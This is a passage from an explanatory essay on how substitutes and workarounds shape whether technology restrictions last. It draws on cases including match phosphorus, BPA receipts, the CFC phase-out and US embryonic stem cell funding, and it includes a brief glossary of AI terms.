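# How substitutes and workarounds decide whether restrictions on a technology last

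## What is the difference between a substitute and a workaround?

Governments have restricted many technologies, including refrigerant gases, nuclear reactors, research on human embryos and genetically modified crops. Legislators now propose restricting the most capable AI systems. A restriction takes something useful from people who had it or hoped for it, and they usually look for another way to get what they wanted. What they find largely determines whether the restriction lasts, and whether it protects anyone while it does. Two rules about chemicals, made about a century apart, turned out very differently for this reason.

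Match factories in the nineteenth century used white phosphorus, which gave many workers "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed the measures European governments tried before prohibition: a 10 per cent ceiling on the phosphorus, ventilating machinery, dental inspections, shorter hours and mouthwash. Cases kept appearing, and in 1906 seven countries signed a treaty at Berne against making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. In 1912 the US Congress put a tax of two cents per hundred on them. By then factories could make matches with a safe alternative, phosphorus sesquisulphide, and the Diamond Match Company, which held the patent, let its competitors use it. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996), an article in an industrial hygiene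 journal, attributes the end of the disease in match factories partly to this compound.

The other rule concerns shop receipts. They are printed on thermal paper, which needs a chemical developer to darken where the printer heats it. The usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which may damage fertility and interferes with hormones. France proposed a limit in 2014, mainly to protect cashiers, and the European Commission adopted one in 2016 that took effect in January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) reports that the amount of BPA paper on the EU market fell by about 101,000 tonnes, or 43 per cent, between 2018 and 2019. Over the same period, paper made with bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative, rose by about 83,000 tonnes, or 80 per cent.

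BPS is not clearly safer than BPA. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another relative of BPA, and found that their hormonal potency was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. Most of those studies used cells in a dish, so they provide little evidence about illness in cashiers. *Dermal Exposure to Bisphenols and Their Analogs*, a systematic review, found that less BPS than BPA passes through the skin, but still concluded that the switch changed the mixture on the paper without necessarily reducing exposure or concern. There is therefore little reason to think that the limit made cashiers much safer.

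The two rules are similar in legal form, since each forbade one substance and left related ones legal. The EU limit, as the European Chemicals Agency's *Annex XVII to REACH* sets it out, covers only bisphenol A, at 0.02 per cent of the paper's weight or more, so BPS paper stayed legal. The American match law of 1912, which an old compilation of revenue laws reprints under the title *White Phosphorus Matches*, did not cover the nonpoisonous forms and compounds of phosphorus, so the safe match stayed legal. The difference between the two cases comes from the alternatives that each rule left legal.

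A *restriction* is any ban, cap, licence rule, funding limit or de facto halt that keeps people from using or developing a technology as far as they otherwise would. A *substitute* is a permitted alternative that gives much of the benefit of the restricted technology without the harm that the restriction targets, as sesquisulphide did when it replaced white phosphorus. A *workaround* is a permitted alternative that gives much of the benefit but also much of the harm, so the rule fails even though everybody obeys it. BPS looks like a workaround. Scientists who study such chemicals call them "regrettable substitutes", according to the reproductive biologist Patricia Hunt, as reported in National Geographic. Workarounds are legal, so the term excludes smuggling and secret production, which are enforcement problems.

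### Cost and harm avoided

Two quantities do most of the work in comparing these cases. Let B be the benefit people would get from the restricted technology and H the harm it would do. Let b and h be the benefit and harm of the alternative. Then:

cost of the restriction = B − b

harm avoided = H − h

Suppose that B = 100 and H = 60, in some unit that lets us compare benefit with harm.

| What people can turn to | b | h | Cost (B − b) | Harm avoided (H − h) |
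|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| A substitute | 90 | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| A workaround | 90 | 55 | 10 | 5 |

If users have no alternative, they lose 100 in benefits and have every reason to fight the restriction. On these numbers their objection is reasonable, because society gives up 100 to prevent 60 in harm. With a substitute, society gives up only 10 and prevents 55. With a workaround, it also gives up 10 but prevents only 5, which is a slightly worse ratio than with no alternative at all.

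In the last two rows, the user loses 10 either way. That is hardly enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, so substitutes and workarounds both quiet the opposition. For the matchmaker or the cashier, though, the rows differ by 50. A workaround may also quiet the campaigners, because they have their law and the manufacturer can print "BPA-free" on the label.

The example also shows why a rule is needed even when a good substitute exists. After subtracting harm, the substitute is worth 85 to society and the original 40. But the harm usually falls on someone other than the user, and a user who counts only the benefit prefers the original's 100 to the substitute's 90. Users choose among the permitted alternatives in the same way, by b alone, because a rule that forbids one substance gives them no reason to care about h. A chemical that closely resembles the original is a convenient stand-in, but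 that resemblance also makes it quite likely to cause the same harm.

Real cases don't fit the table exactly. Even the safe match had an h above zero. Ward reprints a British inspector's account of a man who contracted phossy jaw in the room where a factory dried and finished sesquisulphide. The value of b also varies between users. Until Diamond opened its patent to all, b was a good deal lower for a match maker without access to the patent than for Diamond.

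Whether a firm can afford to go without a technology also depends on whether its competitors must do the same. Ward's main subject was fireworks, where no substitute for white phosphorus was ready. Only three American plants still used it, in a Fourth of July toy popular with children and known by names like "spit devil." Ward counted 14 definite cases of phossy jaw in those plants, two of them fatal. The match laws did not cover fireworks, and the makers had been experimenting for some time to find a less dangerous ingredient. Yet one of them wrote to the Bureau asking for a federal ban. A firm that gave up the toy alone would lose customers to its rivals, whereas a ban would make every firm give it up at once.

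### Three ways a restriction can end up

Once people have an alternative, a restriction may stay in force because keeping it demands little of them. The Berne treaty against white phosphorus matches is an example. By 1925 most of the world's nations had joined it, including Japan, India and China, and match workers had benefited greatly. Denmark had banned the matches in 1874, and according to Ward's summary of a British inquiry of 1899, no Danish cases were known after the ban.

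A restriction may also stay in law and do very little. On the evidence so far, the limit on BPA in receipts is an example. Paper makers moved to comply before the deadline, and the European Chemicals Agency projected that paper made with BPS, another bisphenol, would make up 61 per cent of the EU market by 2022. Officials can respond with a wider rule that removes the nearest workaround, though manufacturers then start looking for another. Germany proposed restricting BPA together with other hormone-disrupting bisphenols, and *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data*, a study of Europeans' exposure to such chemicals, links that proposal to the switch to BPS.

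A restriction can also disappear or be forgotten because nobody needs the forbidden thing any more. Congress repealed the tax on white phosphorus matches on 4 October 1976, the same day as old taxes on adulterated butter and cotton futures, according to the notes in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015). A year earlier, the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Explanation of "Deadwood" Provisions* (1975) had described a bill to remove tax provisions that were obsolete or rarely used. It is a reasonable guess, but no more than that, that the match tax was repealed for a similar reason. This may be the most complete success a restriction can have, even though it looks like a defeat in a list of repealed laws. But repeal is harmless only if the people choosing between the alternative and the original think the alternative is at least as good. If they still think it is worse, some of them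 will go back to the original.

The statute book is therefore a poor guide. A law in force may protect nobody, and a repealed one may have finished its work.

### Disputed harms and moving targets

People often disagree about what H and h measure, and neither formula accounts for this. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and coal replaced part of their output. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, cites an estimate that closing half the stations added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated gain from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year.

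Someone who counts all deaths and damage alike will find that coal was worse than an ordinary workaround, because h was larger than H and the harm avoided was therefore negative. Someone who objected to reactor accidents and long-lived waste will call coal a substitute, because a coal plant produces neither. Both are using the words correctly, but they disagree about which harm the restriction was meant to prevent, and measuring the alternative won't settle that. The dispute over embryonic stem cells was similar in some ways.

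Another difficulty is that b changes after a ban. A ban makes the old way costly, so people who would never have bothered to look for a new way begin to look. Economists call invention prompted by such a rule, or by a change in price, *induced innovation*. It tends to make early estimates of a ban's cost too high, because they calculate B − b using b as it stood on the day of the ban. But induced innovation doesn't necessarily reduce harm, since a rule rewards any invention that restores the benefit while staying within its wording, whether that invention is a clean substitute or a clever workaround.

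B can also change, or a restriction can keep it from changing. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, argues that limits on deploying a technology also hold back its development, because makers learn to build a thing cheaply and safely by building it. The gap between B and b may then shrink, because the alternative improves while the forbidden technology stays crude and expensive. This can seem to vindicate the ban, even though the ban partly caused it. Korzekwa's example is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents of experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is partly because opponents have stopped the experiments.

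Some restrictions only spread an alternative that already exists, which is easy to mistake for induced innovation. The sesquisulphide match already existed when Congress passed the match tax, and the EU market for BPS paper was already about 64,000 tonnes in 2014, the year of the French proposal. It is harder to say whether the ban on CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy ozone, did more than spread existing alternatives.

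### Restrictions that last although they are expensive

Restrictions last more easily when people give up little by following them, but some well-known ones have lasted for decades even though people appear to have given up an enormous amount. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases, in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect them. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly.

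AI Impacts' index of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates the value forgone by resisting geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Its estimates are $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for nuclear power, and $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in all for challenge trials of covid vaccines. These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. In a summary of the project, Korzekwa is vaguer about the trials ("many thousands of lives") and warns that some of the writing is more confident than the beliefs behind it.

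The two estimates also measure different things. The nuclear study calculates something like B − b. It assumes that, under gentler regulation, nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal and about the same as natural gas. Moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year in direct costs, while moving the same amount from gas would save almost nothing. The forgone value, before counting pollution, therefore depends on which alternative nuclear would replace. The trillions for geoengineering are closer to B alone, because they represent most of the damage from climate change that the particles would prevent, without subtracting what other ways of preventing it could achieve.

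The temptation to use geoengineering becomes much smaller when AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) considers particular actors and their alternatives. Spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, compared with or on top of its existing climate policy. A coastal city can build levees for the same money or less, so the restriction costs it nothing. Korzekwa concedes that it is unclear whether anyone faced a temptation closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion, and that this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

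That partly explains how restrictions with large downsides survive. Society may lose a great deal from them while no single actor loses much, or feels the loss strongly enough to fight. Korzekwa adds two reasons. First, regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. Second, social norms make defiance risky in itself. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules could lose its standing in medicine, and perhaps be forced to close.

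The three studies also have a selection problem. A search for valuable technologies left unpursued will find restrictions that held despite a large B − b. It will miss those that collapsed when B − b was equally large, and it will tend to pass over those where a good substitute made B − b small. (CFCs appear in the index as a plausible case that AI Impacts has not investigated.) The studies therefore show that a restriction can last when B − b is large, but not how often this happens.

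The geoengineering case isn't closed either. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote that nobody was running outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles, and that two attempts since 2010 had come to nothing. A hostile opinion piece in CleanTechnica (2026) says that private companies, including one called Stardust, are developing geoengineering for profit under very little regulation. The restraint that Heninger described rested largely on the disapproval of climate scientists and on the public funders who listen to them, but a company with private investors needs neither the scientists' approval nor public funding.

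### Some terms from AI

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During *training*, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Inference* means running the trained model to get answers or work from it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule can impose duties or a ban on any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount. *Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, so its developer cannot take it back. If a rule halts training but not inference, people can go on using the models that already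 exist.

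## Did substitutes make the CFC ban possible, or did the ban create them?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers began using them in 1928 as a substitute for earlier refrigerants, which were toxic or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were also cheap and extremely stable. By the 1970s manufacturers were using them to propel deodorant out of cans, blow bubbles into foam, cool cars and offices, and clean circuit boards. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity.

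CFCs turned out to be harmful because they are so stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that almost all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases slowly rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

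In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, calculates that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

Few people dispute that the Montreal Protocol worked, but they disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so the protocol was largely in their interest. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought it had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. If substitutes have to come first, governments should wait for them before restricting a technology, but if restrictions bring substitutes about,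 a government that waits may never get them.

### Old molecules, new products

A good replacement for a CFC has to boil at about the same temperature and behave similarly in a compressor, so chemists looked for similar molecules with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has one carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon. The hydrogen makes the molecule easier to break down in the lower atmosphere, so less of it reaches the stratosphere, and HFCs have no chlorine to release there. HCFCs therefore do much less harm to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs do almost none.

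Neither family was new in 1987. The earliest patents date from the 1930s, and factories were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale, although its toxicity limited its uses. But Dugoua describes the compounds as new to the industry, because nobody knew how to make most of the others cheaply in bulk, how years of exposure would affect people, or how to adapt existing equipment to them. She finds, for example, that patents on lubricants became an important part of the field only after 1987.

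Before the treaty, substitutes existed as chemical compounds, but a manufacturer could not have bought one to fill the next year's refrigerators.

### DuPont stops and starts

DuPont started looking for alternatives in the 1970s. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* puts its spending in the second half of the decade at about $70 million. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

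According to Dugoua, who relies here on Edward Parson's history of ozone policy, manufacturers then ended their research programmes around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The Reagan administration was hostile to new rules, and reports from the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered the expected loss of ozone from more than 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never compete on price.

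In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence and found that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tried. Steed also thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. That September DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs, and it revived its research into substitutes the same year.

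DuPont did not favour a ban until March 1988, when a NASA panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. At that point the industry did not expect to produce HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigeration, commercially before 1993. A year later, DuPont said that production would begin by the end of 1990. It had committed more than $30 million to the search for alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Without adjusting for inflation, the total was about as much as it had committed in the second half of the 1970s.

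The gap in DuPont's research is good evidence that the alternatives needed regulation. DuPont had a promising molecule and a patented process, dropped the work when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely. If HFC-134a could have displaced CFCs by itself, DuPont could have sold it in the early 1980s. But the prospect of regulation was enough to restart the research, a year before anyone signed the treaty. In 1986 DuPont's staff were worrying about American law at least as much as about a treaty.

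### Was it good business?

Maxwell and Briscoe largely attribute DuPont's change of position to its commercial interests. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and a ban followed in 1978. That left American producers with too many factories. The real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts.

The new chemicals looked like a better business than CFCs for large producers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs. Making them took sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, so only a few large companies could compete. Buyers would have less reason to object to the higher price because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In 1988, the head of DuPont's Freon division said, "There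 is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there," according to Dialogue Earth.

DuPont may well have gained from the restriction, because it stood to earn more from the permitted alternative than from CFCs. Users did face a cost, but it was spread over millions of refrigerators and air conditioners.

Profit may not fully explain DuPont's support for the ban. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987, and the producers had fought regulation for over ten years, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected to profit from it. Events also did not go as DuPont had planned. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and set an eventual end date for HCFC-22, and many customers found ways to do without fluorinated chemicals entirely. DuPont's managers said they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial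 effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont made the commercial choice in 1986. This is plausible, but they infer the motive mostly from market conditions and from what DuPont officials told them.

DuPont could profit from substitutes only if governments banned CFCs for it and its competitors alike, because a chemical that costs five to ten times as much as its rival has no market while the rival is legal. The profit argument therefore doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that the treaty merely formalized what industry was going to do anyway. The fireworks maker who asked for a federal ban on white phosphorus was in a position similar to DuPont's, except that he had no substitute to sell.

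### Counting patents

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested that idea in the first quantitative study of whether the Montreal Protocol caused innovation.

She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searched for their names in American patents and scientific journals, finding 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, she used a comparison group of 28 chemicals from the American list of hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Before 1987, the patent counts of the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, the count for CFC substitutes rose relative to the comparison group's.

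Relative to the comparison group, the average substitute gained about 21 patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4 a year. Articles increased by more than 500 per cent.

Dugoua's other method gives smaller estimates. It treats all 14 molecules as one and compares them with a weighted mixture of other chemicals that had followed a similar path before the treaty. By this method, patents rose by about 135 per cent, or 84 a year, and articles by about 180 per cent. Part of the difference comes from double counting. A patent that mentions three substitutes counts three times in the first calculation and once in the second, and more than a third of the patents mention at least two. The lower figure is therefore safer to quote, and is still large.

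The increase in patents is less surprising given how much prices were expected to rise. A 1983 study estimated that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. If that is right, each 10 per cent rise in price went with roughly 1.4 to 2.7 per cent more patents, broadly in line with what economists have found for energy prices.

If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would probably have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed and competitors had the same incentive. Monthly patent counts rose gradually instead. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents. DuPont and its rival Allied probably had a head start, since they applied for some unusually influential patents within weeks of the signing, but most of their patents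 came after 1989.

The comparison group accounts for anything that affected industrial chemistry in general, but not for events other than the treaty that affected only ozone, such as the discovery of the hole. To check whether consumer pressure could explain the increase, Dugoua looked separately at six substitutes whose uses shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers, and found a similar rise for almost all of them. Her estimate still combines the effects of the signing, the ratifications, the amendments of 1990 and 1992 and the American law of 1990. It is therefore strong evidence that restricting CFCs led to research on replacements, but weaker evidence about which restriction did it. Patents also measure research effort rather than the quality of the resulting products.

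### How the deadlines moved

The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that large environmental agreements succeed only when cutting pollution is cheap, in which case countries would have done most of it anyway. The Montreal Protocol was the standard example. Dugoua replies that the 1987 treaty was cheap because it asked for little. Companies could make much of the required cut by recycling CFCs and wasting less. Cutting the last half was expensive, and governments agreed to that only after companies had spent a few years working on it.

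| Meeting | Deadline for CFCs in industrialised countries | Deadline for HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half by 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | All by 2000 | Voluntary: 2040 at the latest, 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | All by 1996 | 2020, with some air conditioning allowed until 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | 2020, plus ten years to service old equipment |

Falkner, a political scientist, gives companies more of the credit for this tightening. Governments never seriously considered running their own research to find substitutes, so they depended on industry to tell them what was possible. Thirteen CFC producers pooled their toxicity tests soon after the treaty was signed. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs a year before President Bush accepted a phase-out by 2000. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst announced that it would stop making them by 1995, which encouraged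 its government to press for an earlier date in Europe.

The treaty also had a formal way to turn technical progress into law. The UN Environment Programme set up expert panels, with many members from industry, to report on what users could do without. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that existing methods could cut the regulated CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. In 1991 it predicted that consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of schedule, and that users could give up virtually all CFCs between 1995 and 1997. In 1992 the parties moved the deadline to 1996.

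The influence probably ran both ways. Companies invested in substitutes because they expected tighter rules, and that investment led governments to tighten them. It also gave the companies selling the substitutes a say in how long those substitutes would stay legal. The chemical industry defended CFCs in the 1980s, but by the 1990s it was lobbying for HCFCs instead. In 1995 the panel found that ending HCFCs earlier, in 2015, was technically feasible but too expensive, because it would strand equipment with years of life left. Environmental groups complained that the resulting timetable put industry's interests ahead of protecting the ozone layer.

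### Easy uses and hard ones

The treaty applied to many uses at once, which makes it possible to compare them under nearly the same legal pressure.

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to replace. American firms had switched to pumps, roll-ons and other propellants in the 1970s with hardly any new research, and patent counts barely changed. European manufacturers had resisted switching. After 1987 they first expected to use HCFC-22, but when a few brands began to advertise "ozone friendly" cans, the rest followed them to hydrocarbons such as butane. These required some investment in factories but were cheaper than HCFCs and harmless to ozone. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFC use in spray cans by 90 per cent by the end of 1990.

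The switch away from CFC solvents went almost as well, although it had looked harder. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113 and said they could not easily replace it. Chemical firms thought it would be harder to replace than the refrigerants, and the US military, the largest buyer of electronics, required its use. In 1988, AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm showed that a cleaner derived from natural products could replace CFC-113. Other companies changed the manufacturing process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

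The replacement of CFC-113 is perhaps the best single case for the view that a ban can create its own substitutes. Anyone estimating the cost of a ban in 1987 would have assumed that CFC-113 was close to essential. The people who used it came up with the replacement, though they had paid little attention to the question until they had to. Even the chemical companies, which knew more about solvents than anyone, were looking for another chemical, though users often turned out not to need one.

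In refrigeration, by contrast, the use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Technical obstacles were one reason, but Falkner also blames the close ties between refrigerator makers and their chemical suppliers. The makers waited for the suppliers to offer substitutes, which turned out to be HCFC-22 and later HFC-134a. Hydrocarbons were a possible alternative here too. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators that ran on them. Four years later, hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States, where the industry had already chosen HFC-134a.

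Car makers were also slow. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but 140 million cars on American roads had air conditioners that needed them. The US government, which had been urging everyone to move faster, had to ask DuPont to keep making them for another year.

In medicine and farming the delays were much longer. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to carry the drug into the lungs, and a new propellant required new clinical trials. American regulators approved the first salbutamol inhaler with an HFC propellant in 1996, but the CFC versions stayed on sale until the end of 2008, and the last CFC inhalers for other drugs until 2013. Halons put out fires without ruining electronics or suffocating people. Industrialised countries stopped producing them in 1994, but the treaty let owners keep using and recycling what they had, and airliners still carry halon extinguishers in their cargo holds.

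Methyl bromide was the hardest to phase out. Farmers injected it into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds together, and no single alternative worked as well against all three. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it in 2005. That year the parties allowed the United States about 9,500 tonnes, more than a third of what it had used in 1991, mostly for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries. The allowance shrank each year, and the last one for Californian strawberry fields, in 2016, was about 230 tonnes. Fumigating traded goods to keep out pests has always been exempt.

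Poor substitutes weakened the restriction mostly by delaying it. The exemptions had to be renewed, and each time applicants had to show that they had looked for alternatives. A permanent exemption, like the one for traded goods, puts no pressure on anyone to look.

### The climate problem

HFCs solved the problem the treaty was written to solve, ozone loss, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet roughly 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HFCs are therefore a substitute if the harm in question is ozone loss, but closer to a workaround if it is climate change.

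Even that is a little unfair, because CFC-12 is several times worse for the climate than HFC-134a, so the switch reduced warming as well. But demand for cooling kept growing, and people bought HFCs to meet it. Falkner notes that industry and officials were so keen to get replacements onto the market that they largely ignored warnings that HCFCs and HFCs might need regulating too. By 1991 some car executives were already worried about HFC-134a.

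In 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs too. Industrialised countries are to reduce them by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Kigali Amendment shows that a treaty that already has panels, a fund and regular meetings can be extended as the industry moves from one alternative to the next. But the amendment took almost thirty years, and by then air conditioners all over the world contained HFCs.

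The fund pays for much of the work in poorer countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money.

### Cheating and leaks

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once a common gas for making foam, had been rising since about 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply.

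The smuggling and secret production of CFC-11 broke the law, so they weren't workarounds, but they had a similar cause. The legal alternatives were good enough for most foam makers but slightly worse or more expensive than CFC-11. A substitute can remove most of the opposition to a ban and still leave a few people with a reason to break it. The violators were caught because CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere, where monitoring stations can measure it regardless of what governments report.

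The same kind of measurement has now exposed a weakness in the rules. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, and only requires countries to report the amounts. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed that just 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape and that production would decline. *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives the study's projected escape rate as 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century if nothing changes. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

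The Ozone Secretariat says the atmosphere also contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can explain. Factories produce this especially potent greenhouse gas as a by-product when they make HCFC-22. In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

None of this has reversed the overall result. The Secretariat says that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the hole with NASA, attributes the extra loss to weather and says that long-term recovery is on track. The next full scientific assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment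 of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The feedstock exemption will be harder to close than it looks because chemical companies need one of the substances it covers, carbon tetrachloride, to make some of the refrigerants now replacing HFCs. The treaty bans carbon tetrachloride for most other purposes.

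## Did induced pluripotent stem cells end the fight over embryo research?

The two sides in the American dispute over embryonic stem cells disagreed about whether the restricted research did any harm, whereas nobody in the dispute over CFCs wanted to lose the ozone layer. But in 2006 a Japanese laboratory found a technical alternative, and many people expected it to end the argument.

Stem cells can keep dividing and can turn into more specialised cells. Most stem cells in an adult can produce only a limited range of cell types. Those in bone marrow make blood, for example, and doctors have transplanted them since the 1950s, according to The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates*. *Pluripotent* stem cells can become any type of cell in the body, so a laboratory could in principle use them to grow heart muscle, neurons or the cells that make insulin.

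An embryo has pluripotent cells for only a short time. About five days after fertilisation it is a hollow ball called a blastocyst. The outer layer will form much of the placenta, and a clump of pluripotent cells inside will form the body. In 1998 the biologist James Thomson became the first to grow human embryonic stem cells, by removing that clump from embryos donated by fertility patients. Removing the clump destroys the embryo. The resulting cells, called a *line*, can multiply indefinitely, so one embryo can supply laboratories for decades.

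### What the law restricted

Many Americans think it is wrong to destroy an embryo for research. In response, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services every year since 1996. The amendment forbids federal funding for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death", as quoted in Scientific American's *Dispute over Stem Cells*. Successive administrations took this to mean that the government could not pay anyone to derive a stem cell line from embryos but could pay for later research on the cells.

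In August 2001 President George W. Bush narrowed that opening. Federal grants could support research on about 60 existing lines but not on new ones, so that no scientist would destroy an embryo in the hope of a grant. Only about 21 of the lines proved usable. Congress voted twice to loosen the limit, and Bush vetoed both bills.

Both rules limited only federal funding, so a company, a private foundation or a state could still pay for new lines. In 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. State money gave scientists much of what the federal government had refused them, and the research still destroyed embryos. Scientists therefore had a workaround for the funding limit several years before induced pluripotent stem cells became available as a substitute for embryonic ones.

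The workaround served some researchers better than others. For *Democracy Derived?* (2011), Scott, McCormick and colleagues surveyed 118 researchers at the 2010 meeting of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body. One said, "I'm glad I'm in California." Another had given up federal funding to work on the cell lines the project needed, and a third had moved from the United States to Belgium to derive new ones.

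The damage from the restrictions is harder to find in national statistics. Some studies of publication counts concluded that the United States was falling behind, but *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found that its contribution stayed high throughout the decade. Critics also blamed Bush's policy for the field's reliance on a few old lines, mainly two called H1 and H9. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) reports that laboratories' choice of lines did not depend on whether their country's policy was strict or permissive.

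### Looking for a way out

In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, published a white paper on ways to get pluripotent cells without destroying embryos. It considered four:

- taking cells from embryos that had already stopped developing
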